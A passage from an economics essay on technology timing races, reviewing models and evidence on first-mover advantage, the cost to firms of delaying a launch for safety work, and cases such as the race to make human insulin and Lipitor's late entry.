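*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two identical firms that can each adopt a technology that cuts production costs. The price of adopting it falls over time, so a firm saves money by waiting. But the first firm to adopt takes profit from its rival and gains more from adopting than the second firm will.

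At first the technology is so expensive that following is worth more than leading. Later, leading is worth more, and its value peaks on some date, say in year five. If one firm plans to adopt on that date, the other does better by adopting a day earlier, which gives the first a reason to adopt a day before that. This continues back to the date when leading and following are worth the same. One firm adopts then, and the other follows much later. Both make the same total profit because the leader's losses from adopting too early offset its gains from the head start.

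The rush depends on firms being able to see and respond to each other's moves. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1981 that if firms must commit to their adoption dates in advance, the first to adopt keeps its advantage. There is some evidence that firms rush in practice. Hoppe reports that a study of American newspapers in the 1960s found that a paper was less likely to adopt offset presses if its only local rival had closed.

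Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception. If the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date. Suppose that going first earns a firm an extra $1 million a month until its rival catches up, that neither firm is much better off once both have the technology, and that waiting another year would save $3 million. If the rival can catch up in two months, going first earns $2 million but gives up $3 million in savings, so neither firm has a reason to do it. If the rival needs six months, going first earns $6 million, so each firm has a reason to go first. Even in the two-month case, the early rush is also an equilibrium, so both firms may still rush if each expects the other to.

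Doubts about a rival's abilities can also prevent a rush. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) supposed that each firm thinks its rival might be an imitator, which can copy a new technology but can't introduce one. A capable firm can then hold back and let its rival take it for an imitator, which gives the rival less reason to hurry. Even a 1% doubt lets both firms wait through about 40% of the time between the rush date and the leader's best date, if the advantage of leading over following grows a fifth as fast as the value of leading. Hendricks points to a laboratory game with a similar structure, in which theory predicts that the first player will end the game at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games.

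With more than two firms, competition to be second can remove the advantage of being first. If the second firm to launch earns enough more than the third, firms compete for second place, and the second launch comes early. A firm that wanted a period of monopoly would have to launch even earlier, when costs are higher. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that if a monopoly isn't much more profitable than sharing the market with one rival, no firm launches that early, and the first two launch together.

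### When the product improves with time

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the technology gets cheaper over time but its quality stays the same. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a technology whose quality rises steadily with time. Each of two firms launches once, at whatever quality the technology has reached by then. The first to launch has a monopoly until the second launches a better product. After that, each firm's profit depends on the difference in quality between the two products.

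The second firm has the easier decision. Once its rival has launched, nobody can get in ahead of it, so it waits until another year of improvement would no longer make up for another year without sales. The first firm knows how long this wait will be and picks its own date accordingly. What happens next depends on where the two value curves cross:

- If they cross before the leader's best date, leading is worth more than following on that date. Each firm tries to undercut the other, and the first launch moves forward to the crossing. This is preemption.
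- If they cross after the leader's best date, following is worth more on that date, so nobody wants to undercut. One firm launches at the time that suits it best, while the other holds its product back and earns more. This is *maturation*.

An invented example shows both outcomes. Quality, x, equals the number of years since the breakthrough. A monopolist earns x million dollars a year. When both firms are in the market, the firm with the better product earns a times the quality gap, and the other earns b times the gap. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

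If the second firm waits θ years, its profit is worth e^(−0.1θ) × 10aθ at the time of the first launch. This is highest when θ is 10, whatever the value of a. The values of leading and following, in millions of dollars, are then

L(x) = e^(−0.1x) × (6.32x + 36.8b)

F(x) = e^(−0.1x) × 36.8a

The term 6.32x is the leader's monopoly profit over ten years, and the terms with 36.8 are the firms' profits once they share the market. The curves cross at 5.82(a − b) years, and L peaks at 10 − 5.82b years. When b is 0.2, the result depends on a as follows.

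| | a = 1 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curves cross | 4.7 years | 13.4 years |
| Leader's best date | 8.8 years | 8.8 years |
| First launch | 4.7 years | 8.8 years |
| Second launch | 14.7 years | 18.8 years |
| First firm's total profit | $23.1m | $26.1m |
| Second firm's total profit | $23.1m | $38.0m |

The outcome switches from preemption to maturation when a reaches e − 1, or about 1.72. The value of b does not affect this threshold, because it moves the crossing and the leader's best date by the same amount.

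In Dutta and colleagues' illustration, buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. The paper's price formulas imply that the better product gets at least two thirds of the buyers, in a rush as well as in maturation. So the firm that launches first can still lose most of the market ten years later.

### What a delay costs in each case

Suppose a safety step prevents one firm from launching until a year after the rush date of 4.7 years. If the firm keeps the delay secret, its rival launches at 4.7 years as planned. The cautious firm becomes the follower and loses nothing, since leading and following are worth the same on that date. If the firm announces the delay, the rival can use the extra year to improve its product and launch just before the cautious firm is ready. The cautious firm's profit then falls by about 9%, to $20.9 million. As in the race with secret sprints, a firm loses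 more if it announces its delay, but here the announcement slows the rival, delaying the first launch by a year.

In the maturation case, delay reduces profit very little as long as the product keeps improving. If the second firm waits 11 years instead of 10, it loses a year of sales but sells a better product afterwards, so its profit falls by only 0.5%. The first firm loses about as little if it launches a year after its best date.

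How often maturation occurs is less clear. When a is 2.5, the second firm earns $25 million a year with a rival in the market, though a monopolist selling the same product would earn only $18.8 million. That makes sense only if the first product helps create demand for the second, for instance by teaching buyers what it is for. Otherwise, with b at 0.2, maturation is possible only in the narrow range of a between 1.72 and about 1.88.

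Dutta and colleagues' illustration has a similar weakness. Their formulas produce maturation only if the buyer who cares least about quality would pay less than about 3.4% of what the buyer who cares most would pay for it. Dutta and colleagues also assume that everyone buys from one firm or the other, which is implausible when some buyers barely value the product. Hoppe lets buyers buy from neither, and reports that firms then always race if quality improves at no cost to them, because a temporary monopoly is worth more than having the better product later.

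Development usually does cost money. *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition* (Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube, 2001) shows that if improving the product is expensive enough, the result reverses and the second firm earns more than the first. Its advantage grows as costs rise.

Adding a flat development cost to the example shows how this can happen. With a at 1, the firms raced when development was free. If each must instead spend $3.5 million a year until it launches, the second firm can no longer afford to wait ten years. It launches 6.5 years after the first, which shortens the first firm's monopoly. The curves now cross at 2.2 years, after the leader's best date of 1.3 years. The first firm makes $7.1 million in all and the second makes $11.0 million. In this example, maturation begins once development costs exceed about $3.1 million a year, and the second firm never earns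 more than a monopolist with the same product would.

Customer loyalty, by contrast, favors the first firm. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) gives an example in which customers get used to the first product. If the second firm launches immediately after the first, they share the market equally. If it waits one period, the first firm has 70% of the market, and if it waits four, 93%. A much better later product may still fail to win these customers, so how easily buyers can switch matters as much as how fast the product improves.

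### When an established firm would rather wait

Dutta and colleagues found that an established firm's reluctance to replace its own product, the basis of Reinganum's objection above, can force it to launch first. Suppose that in the maturation example one firm earns $1 million a year from a product that the new technology will make obsolete. Both firms know that the newcomer would launch after 8.8 years if it went first, and that the established firm would launch after 10.4 years if it went first. If the newcomer hasn't launched by 8.8 years, the established firm can infer that the newcomer plans to go second. The established firm's best option is then to go first, with the worse product.

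This works only if the old product isn't too profitable. If it earns more than about $2.4 million a year, the established firm would wait so long that the newcomer does better by going first, leaving the established firm the later, more profitable place. A firm with valuable existing business can therefore safely be patient, but one with a small existing business may be hurt if its rival knows it will wait.

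### Hidden progress

In these games each firm knows exactly how good its rival's product is. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead studied firms whose innovations improve in random jumps that rivals can't see. Each firm stops and files its patent once its innovation is good enough. That standard falls over time, because the longer the contest lasts, the more the firm fears that its rival is about to finish.

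Even so, firms generally wait longer to launch when they can't see each other's progress. When progress is public, a firm that sees its rival getting close stops development and launches early. The rival expects this and launches even earlier, so the quality firms require before launching falls sharply. Secrecy prevents this because neither firm knows whether the other is close. A firm that publishes impressive early results to attract investors may therefore lead its rivals to launch sooner.

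In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015) examine a harsher contest, in which the first to disclose a finding gets all the credit. Each researcher has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret and decides how long to develop it. Charles Darwin faced this choice in 1856, when a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace made him consider publishing a short account of natural selection before finishing a full one. He kept working on the full account until 1858, when Wallace sent him a statement of the same theory. Their papers were read together that July.

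A researcher should disclose an idea once its monthly percentage growth in value falls to the chance that a rival will disclose first that month. Suppose that value grows in proportion to development time and that the rival has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each month. Leaving discounting aside, the researcher should spend 20 months developing the idea. If the rival's chance is 10%, the researcher should spend only ten. So anything that speeds up everyone's discoveries but not their development leads to hastier work. Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that more capable researchers develop their ideas for longer than less capable rivals.

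Hidden progress can also discourage testing. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two firms that can test whether a technology works before they commit to it, without seeing each other's tests or decisions. Even if the tests are free, both firms may skip them and choose at random between going ahead and giving up, because the rival could move first while a test is under way. Subsidies alone may therefore not persuade firms in a close race to run safety tests.

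When a launch would reveal information useful to rivals, each firm may wait for another to launch first. In one of Hoppe's models, firms don't know whether a technology will be profitable until one of them adopts it. They race to adopt it if success is likely, but if success is unlikely enough, the second firm does better because it learns from the first. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, find that the chance to learn from a rival can make both firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that AI developers could wait too long or not long enough.

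### Safety that buyers can see

The effect of a safety measure on the later firm's profit depends mainly on whether buyers treat the result as a better product. If they do, the months spent on it raise x like any other improvement, and the later firm in the maturation example loses only 0.5% of its profit by spending an eleventh year on it. If buyers see no difference, the extra year only delays the launch, and the firm's profit falls by 9.5%, though it still earns more than the first firm. But if work that buyers don't notice adds more than about two and a half years to the second firm's wait, following is no longer attractive enough to keep the firms from racing to be first.

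Buyers can usually judge a safety feature if failures are common, happen soon after purchase and hurt the person who chose the product. A program that crashes every day loses customers quickly. Rare failures are much harder to judge. Suppose one model of a machine fails dangerously once in 10,000 years of use and a safer model fails half as often. A company that owns 100 machines would expect one failure in a century with the first model and one in two centuries with the second, so it could learn almost nothing from its own experience. A public register covering a million machines of each model would show about 100 failures a year for the first and 50 for the second. Good records can therefore help a firm sell safety that buyers could not otherwise see. A notorious accident can do the same, as when crashes discredited the Comet, the first jet airliner, before Boeing launched its 707.

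When a product must be approved before it can be sold, safety has commercial value even if buyers never look at the evidence. Bobtcheff and colleagues give the example of a drug company deciding how many tests to run before it applies for approval. More tests give a rival time to get ahead, but they also make approval more likely. If approval weren't required, tests for a rare side effect might not increase the company's sales.

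Even buyers who know that a product endangers other people may refuse to pay more for a safer one. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two AI developers whose systems become more useful and less harmful with time. Customers pay for the usefulness, but much of the harm falls on society. Both developers release too early, and the more of the market the first to release captures, the earlier they release.

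Under Qi's assumption, any developer that waits to please its customers also makes its system safer. That is generous, because some safety work does not please customers. A developer might spend months making a model refuse to help with weapons, and few customers would notice. If the model also refuses some harmless requests, customers may think it has got worse. The developer then loses sales because of the delay, and the safeguard reduces the quality advantage that could have won them back.

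## What second place costs, and what a safety failure costs

Two quantities in the models must be estimated from evidence. The first is the gap between first and second place, which determines W in the profit test and the market-share points at risk in the position test. The second is K, the cost of a safety failure to the firm that caused it. Researchers have estimated the gap mainly from records of when brands entered their markets, and K mainly from stock prices after recalls and crashes.

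### Market share by order of entry

Urban, Carter and colleagues (1986) made the classic estimate for consumer products in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*. They fitted a formula to 82 brands in 24 categories and checked its predictions on 47 more brands in another 12. The formula predicts a brand's share from its order of entry, the time between entries, its advertising and how well its positioning suits buyers. Other things equal, the second brand gets 71% as much share as the pioneer and the third gets 58%. In a category with three brands, that means shares of about 44%, 31% and 25%.

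A firm that falls from first to second place then loses 13 points. The position test in the opening section used 50. With 13 instead, a 3% chance of losing first place lowers the firm's expected share by 0.4 points. The safety measure saves 1.2 points, so it now raises the firm's expected share overall.

Earlier entrants can hold a larger market share than later ones even where rivals can easily copy the product. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) reviews a study of money market funds in which the first fund of its kind had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. The drop from second to third was 13.5 percentage points, compared with 10 from first to second.

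These figures measure the share a leader loses by launching second instead of first. Many safety measures only shorten the leader's lead, as the FDA's longer reviews did for most of the device makers in Stern's study. If only launch order matters, the leader loses no share from such a delay unless a rival overtakes it, and then it loses 13 points. But Brown and Lattin (1994) argued in *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage*, partly from Urban and colleagues' own data, that a brand's advantage also grows with its time on the market, because buyers have longer to learn about it and come to prefer it. On that view, a leader that delays but still launches first also loses a little share.

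It is harder to show that being early causes the higher share, because better firms may also enter sooner. In one large sample of consumer businesses, pioneers had an average share of 29%, but pioneering itself made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. Controlling for quality may hide part of the benefit of being early, since a firm that starts early has longer to improve its product.

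Washington State used a lottery to decide the order in which marijuana shops could enter local markets, so the first shops to enter weren't necessarily the better firms. *Three Essays on Entry Timing* found that these pioneers were more likely to have an advantage where rivalry was stronger. However, shops selling a familiar product differ greatly from firms in a technology race.

### Pioneers that failed

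Many early studies had a more basic flaw in that they counted only firms still in business. If pioneering is riskier than following but both lead to the same market share on average, this *survivor bias* can make pioneering look more rewarding than it is.

| | Pioneers | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that enter | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that fail | 50 | 20 |
| Average share of survivors | 24% | 15% |
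| Average share of all entrants | 12% | 12% |

Among surviving firms, pioneers lead by nine points. But a firm deciding when to launch doesn't know whether it will survive, so the last row is the relevant one for its decision.

Surveys can also misidentify pioneers. Much of the early evidence came from PIMS, a database in which businesses reported their own order of entry, and 52% of them described themselves as pioneers. The question was whether a business was "one of the pioneers", so several competitors in the same market could answer yes.

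In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) tried to find the missing firms by searching old periodicals and books, many written while the markets were forming. They identified the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories. For example, they found that Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before Miller Lite, which Urban and colleagues had treated as the first light beer.

Their results were much worse for pioneers.

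| | PIMS | Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | Not counted | 47% |
| Pioneers' average share | About 29% | 10% |
| Pioneers that lead their market | Almost half | 11% |

Survivor bias explains roughly half of the gap in share. If Golder and Tellis had counted only the surviving pioneers, the average share would have been 19% instead of 10%. They attribute most of the rest to a stricter definition of who came first. Pioneers of durable goods, where technology changed more, failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for other goods.

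Golder and Tellis also looked at *early leaders*, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Only 8% failed, and their average share was 28%. This comparison has a survivor bias of its own, because early leaders are by definition firms that have already beaten their rivals. The 8% failure rate leaves out followers that entered at the same time and never became leaders. A firm that waits can't choose which group it will end up in, so these figures don't show that it should let someone else go first.

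Whether a company counts as a pioneer also depends on how its market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M had a product nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, which they regard as a separate market. Golder and Tellis had already argued that if every new subcategory counts as a market, the leader of each one can be called its pioneer, and the theory of pioneer advantage could never be disproved. Both points are fair, but for the safety question, the useful definition of a market is the set of products buyers would switch between during the delay.

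### Profit, and the speed of the market

Market share can be expensive to hold. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, used PIMS data on consumer and industrial businesses and confirmed that pioneers sold more than followers. Pioneers were also more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years, but their higher costs made them less profitable after that. Patents, a strong market position and buyers who learn little about the alternatives each helped pioneers, and together could make their profit advantage last.

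W can be positive despite a long-run disadvantage, because early profits count for more than later ones. Suppose a pioneer earns $100 million a year more than it would have as a follower for 13 years, then $100 million a year less forever. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, being first is worth about $455 million. That value falls to zero at a discount rate of about 5.3%. But a firm that assumed the first few years' gap would last forever would put W at $1 billion, more than twice its true value.

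Averages like these combine very different markets. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla sorted markets by how fast the technology changes and how fast demand grows. A pioneer is most likely to keep its advantage when both are slow and least likely when both are fast. When both are slow, it has time to build its brand, and no rival can soon offer anything much better. If the technology changes quickly but demand grows slowly, a pioneer may spend years selling to a small market and be out of date by the time most buyers arrive. Lieberman and Montgomery add that a rival can leapfrog a pioneer most easily where buyers agree on what makes a product better, because the rival then needs to improve only on that.

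Being early also does little for a firm whose product depends on something that isn't ready. In the market for machines that print circuits onto chips, firms that were first with a new generation didn't succeed if other suppliers were still struggling with the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed. A firm might lose almost nothing by taking a safety step during such a wait.

Among 45 office products and consumer durables, pioneers generally survived for less time in markets with stronger *network effects*, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The effect reversed for more radical and technologically intensive products. Pioneers also benefited from strong network effects if their product worked with the previous generation but not with rivals' products, because they could inherit existing users and then keep them.

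Firms now have less time alone in a new market. In a study of 46 major innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. A two-month delay is 0.5% of the first period and 5% of the second.

### Whether rivals respond to each other

Few studies have checked whether firms adjust to their rivals as the race models assume. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this with internal data on individual research programmes from ten major drug companies. If the companies were racing, each one's spending should have moved with its rivals'. The link was weak, and scientific opportunity and each firm's own strengths explained spending better. Firms also tended to have more success when their rivals did, as one would expect if companies learned from each other's results. In an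 industry like that, a firm that paused would fall behind on its own work but could keep learning from its rivals' results.

The disk drive industry looked more like a race. Josh Lerner found in 1997 that firms behind the technological leader were the most likely to introduce a better drive, which matches the prediction of the models in which followers work hard.

Hospitals have two competitive reasons to buy an MRI scanner early. A hospital that buys one takes patients from its neighbours, which is a reason to buy sooner even if the neighbours' plans never change. Buying early may also lead a neighbour to delay its own purchase, which is called preemption. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, used data on when American hospitals bought their scanners to estimate the costs and profits behind those decisions, then calculated what would have happened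 without each incentive. Competition changed adoption dates substantially, mostly because hospitals wanted each other's patients. Preemption, which drives the most extreme results in the theory, had a smaller effect.

A firm's loss from delay depends on why it was hurrying. A hospital that hurried to attract patients would lose some of them by waiting two months, and could estimate how many. If it hurried to preempt a neighbouring hospital, the loss would depend on whether the delay changed the neighbour's decision, which is much harder to judge.

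### What scientists lose by coming second

Some of the best evidence on close races comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams often work on the same protein without knowing about each other. Journals require each team to deposit its result in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that keeps the result hidden until about the time of publication. Researchers can use the deposit dates to identify teams that had finished before learning that another team had beaten them.

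Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing teams had completed their work, so the comparison comes close to isolating the value of being first. Losing papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the pair's total. Most of this gap came from where the papers were published, since it was only 4% between papers in the same journal.

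Reputation mattered more than order in some races. When a lesser-known team beat a prominent one, the winner got only 46% of the citations. But losing hurt careers beyond the single paper, as the losers' later work received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer if they were new to the field.

Hill and Stein then asked more than 800 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The last column of the table below covers the real races most like the one in the survey.

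| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the beaten paper still appears | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The errors multiply, so a scientist who believes these estimates expects to lose about 16% of a paper's citations to the risk of coming second, while the expected loss in the most similar races is about 1%. Errors can also multiply in the profit test, where s depends on both the chance that a rival gets past and the chance that it stays ahead. A manager who overestimates each chance threefold will overestimate the cost of delay ninefold.

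That fear seems to affect the science. In *Race to the Bottom*, also from 2025, Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before starting each project to predict how many citations the protein structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, compared with a typical project length of 1.8 years. The results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of how well the model fitted the experimental data.

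The quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to work on, but allowing for the size of the structure reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied publicly funded groups that had less reason to race, because their job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and they published only about a fifth of them in journals. Among these groups, quality fell less as a project's promise rose than it did among other groups. In a survey experiment, scientists who were told that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks. The evidence on speed is the weakest, because when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality remained but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

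Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Each repeat usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first teams to take more time, but they didn't pay for the repeats.

### What a failure costs the firm

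Economists often estimate K with an *event study*, which compares the change in a firm's share price around the date of bad news with the change they would expect from the rest of the market. If a company worth $10 billion falls by 3% on a day when similar companies fall by 1%, the news has cost its shareholders about 2%, or $200 million. This figure is investors' estimate of the whole future cost to the company, including lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Like K, it leaves out harm to other people.

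Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman applied the method to recalls of drugs and cars in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). They found that shareholders lost far more than it cost to destroy or repair the defective products, which suggests that most of the loss came from liability and damage to the firm's reputation. But when George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, they found little evidence of a significant loss. Many car recalls involve a cheap repair to a minor fault, so it would be surprising if every one caused a large loss.

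Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) found that airlines' share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to lost reputation.

The average penalty was still small. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a serious accident cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of the company's value, much less than it cost society. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the United States deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, and the evidence that they reacted afterwards was weak. The 1% average includes accidents for which the airline wasn't to blame, so the penalty when it was to blame was probably higher. For example, if half the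 accidents weren't the airline's fault and cost shareholders nothing, the rest would have cost them about 2% on average.

Even a 2% loss is low by the standards of the profit test. The invented example set K at $6 billion, which is 2% of the value of a $300 billion company. For a $20 billion company, 2% is $400 million. A safety measure that removed a 4% chance of losing that much would save $16 million on average, while the two-month delay in the example cost $220 million. If failures cost firms no more than a typical air crash cost an airline, firms facing delays on that scale would usually gain by skipping the safety work, and only law or conscience would make them do the work.

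The evidence from medical devices is similar. Sriram Thirumalai and Kingshuk Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, found no significant stock-market penalty for the average recall. But device recalls range from corrected labels to implants that surgeons must remove, so the average is weak evidence about the penalty for serious recalls.

Comparing the profits of safe and unsafe firms, instead of using share prices, would be misleading because an unsafe firm's low profits may be a cause of its accidents rather than a result. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied large American airlines over three decades and found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Her result also suggests that competition can raise q by reducing the money available for safety, even if nobody decides to take more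 risk.

### Losses that spread to rivals

Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls also hurt the shareholders of competing firms, even though those firms should pick up the customers who leave. A failure can make buyers distrust that type of product, whoever makes it, or lead them to expect stricter rules and higher prices for everyone.

The two effects have opposite implications for market position. Suppose the three brands from Urban and colleagues' formula share a market worth $10 billion a year, and the leader loses a fifth of its sales because of a serious failure.

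| | Buyers switch to rivals | Buyers leave every brand equally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's sales | $4.4bn to $3.5bn | $4.4bn to $3.5bn |
| Rivals' sales | $5.6bn to $6.5bn | $5.6bn to $4.5bn |
| Leader's share | 44% to 35% | 44%, unchanged |

The leader loses the same revenue in both columns, but it loses nine points of share in the first and none in the second. A firm that cares mainly about its rank has little reason to prevent a failure that would hurt every firm equally. In the second column, rivals bear $1.1 billion of the $2 billion in lost sales, even if they were cautious and did nothing to cause the failure, and the leader's K includes none of that loss.

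A safety failure usually both sends some customers to rivals and reduces demand for the whole industry. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal studied how other airlines' shares moved after a crash. Airlines that flew many of the same routes as the airline that crashed did better than those with little overlap, which suggests that some passengers switched. Airlines with little overlap had few passengers to gain and tended to lose value, as they would if the crash had put some people off flying. A firm estimating the cost of a failure should therefore consider whether frightened buyers would switch to a rival or stop buying the product altogether.

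### From averages to a single race

The figures on second place mostly compare firms that entered years apart. Golder and Tellis's early leaders came 13 years after the pioneers, whereas safety measures usually delay a launch by weeks or months. Dividing the loss from a gap of several years by the number of months in it would assume that every month matters equally, and the race models give good reasons to doubt that. The scientists' races are closer in timing, but their outcomes are measured in citations rather than sales, and a second paper on a protein has some value as confirmation of the first.

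Outcomes are also more uneven than the averages show. In the 16 post-war categories that Golder and Tellis studied, pioneers led their markets for an average of 12 years but a median of five, because a few led for much longer. A firm that expects to lead for 12 years will usually lead for less, but if it plans for five, it may undervalue the small chance of a very long lead, which could make up much of W.

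A firm can judge a delay better from the source of the first mover's advantage than from the average. If it expects a patent, high switching costs or a scarce site to protect whoever launches first, it can ask whether the delay would give a rival that protection. If it can't name such a source, Golder and Tellis's 10% is a more sensible starting point than the 29% from PIMS.

Uneven outcomes are more dangerous on the failure side, because the sample may be missing the worst ones. Suppose that 49 of 50 serious failures each cost a firm 1% of its value and the other one destroys the firm. The average loss is then about 3%. A sample of 30 failures has a 55% chance of containing no ruined firm, and a researcher who drew such a sample would report a loss of 1%. A firm that relied on this estimate would be using a third of the true K and could not detect the error from the data.

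## Case evidence from pharmaceuticals

Drug races are better documented than most technology races. Regulators publish when each drug may go on sale, prescription data show its market share, and a drug that does serious harm is usually withdrawn publicly. The law also requires every company to test a drug before selling it, though a company can do more than the law requires.

### The race to make human insulin

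In the early 1970s, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Biologists then learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and by 1976 several groups hoped to make bacteria produce human insulin. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers voluntarily paused some experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued safety rules in 1976. The mildest containment level, P1, required little more than ordinary laboratory practice. The strictest, P4, applied to natural human genes and required the equivalent of a military biological warfare laboratory.

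Two university groups worked by copying natural genes, one led by Walter Gilbert at Harvard and the other by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Genentech, a start-up that Herbert Boyer of UCSF had co-founded in 1976, paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build a synthetic gene. The economist Scott Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that the NIH rules didn't cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could work in a leased warehouse.

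The UCSF group broke the rules early in 1977. Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a carrier called pBR322, which an NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes this as an honest mistake at first. Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) reports that the group learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for weeks. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the experiment after the NIH certified a different carrier on 18 April.

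The first experiment had succeeded by 2 March, and the group announced the second on 23 May, so the rule delayed the group by at most 12 weeks. UCSF was still the first to clone a mammalian gene. Some people later suspected that the group had not repeated the work as described, because it finished only three weeks after the certification. If they were right, the delay was even shorter. The rule also didn't make the work safer here, since pBR322 proved to be the safer of the two carriers.

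Harvard lost more time. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer than UCSF over similar experiments. Gilbert's team spent a year in a borrowed laboratory at MIT while Harvard built its own, which did not open until 31 October 1978, according to *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978). By July 1978 the team had made bacteria produce a form of rat insulin, but work on the human gene required P4 containment. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, therefore arranged a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. The team's genetic material had become contaminated before the trip, but the researchers discovered this only after doing much of the work, when they had too little time left to start again.

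Genentech's team produced human insulin in bacteria on 24 August 1978. Harvard's case is therefore an example of caution accompanied by a lost race, but how long caution delayed the Harvard team is uncertain. Contamination can ruin an experiment anywhere, but in its own laboratory the team could have prepared new material and tried again, whereas at Porton Down contamination used up its only chance.

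Scott Stern thinks Genentech won mainly because its only goal was a product. Gilbert also had students to train and scientific questions to answer, and he replaced the graduate student on the project at the end of 1977 after slow progress. Harvard also had no reliable way to harvest the insulin, so it would have been well behind in making a drug even if its work at Porton Down had succeeded. Yi gives the rules more weight. Boyer chose the synthetic gene partly to avoid P4 work, and Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, recalled that the safety controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Without the rules, Genentech might have tried to copy the natural gene too, competing with two groups that were already good at it.

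The two explanations fit together. An artificial gene was enough for a company that wanted to sell insulin, but biologists could learn little from it about how natural genes work. The rules therefore slowed the groups that needed the regulated method for their other aims. The rules responded to fears about unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. Genentech's chemists knew exactly what their gene contained, so the company did not win by taking a risk that its rivals avoided.

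Harvard's delay cost Gilbert and Biogen a fortune, but the laboratory race had less effect on the market for insulin. Eli Lilly, the main American producer, could profit from more than one possible winner because it had signed contracts with competing institutions, as Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* recounts. It made a deal with the UCSF group in August 1978 and with Genentech soon after Genentech succeeded. By 1995, Lilly's version of the new insulin had over 60% of American insulin sales. This is close to the case Salant described, in which an entrant wins the research race and licenses the result to the incumbent.

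### Late drugs that sell well

Atorvastatin (Lipitor) is the standard example of a late drug that won. It was the fifth statin, a class of drugs that lower cholesterol, and it reached the market in 1997, nine years after the first. Its peak annual sales were double those of the others, according to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*. Atorvastatin lowered cholesterol more than earlier statins did, and Pfizer's large sales force helped its maker, Warner-Lambert, sell it. This resembles maturation, in which the later firm has the better product and most of the market. But Warner-Lambert was late because it started late, not because a safety step delayed the drug. Lipitor is evidence that a better drug can succeed despite entering the market years late, but this applies to a safety delay only if the delay also makes the drug better.

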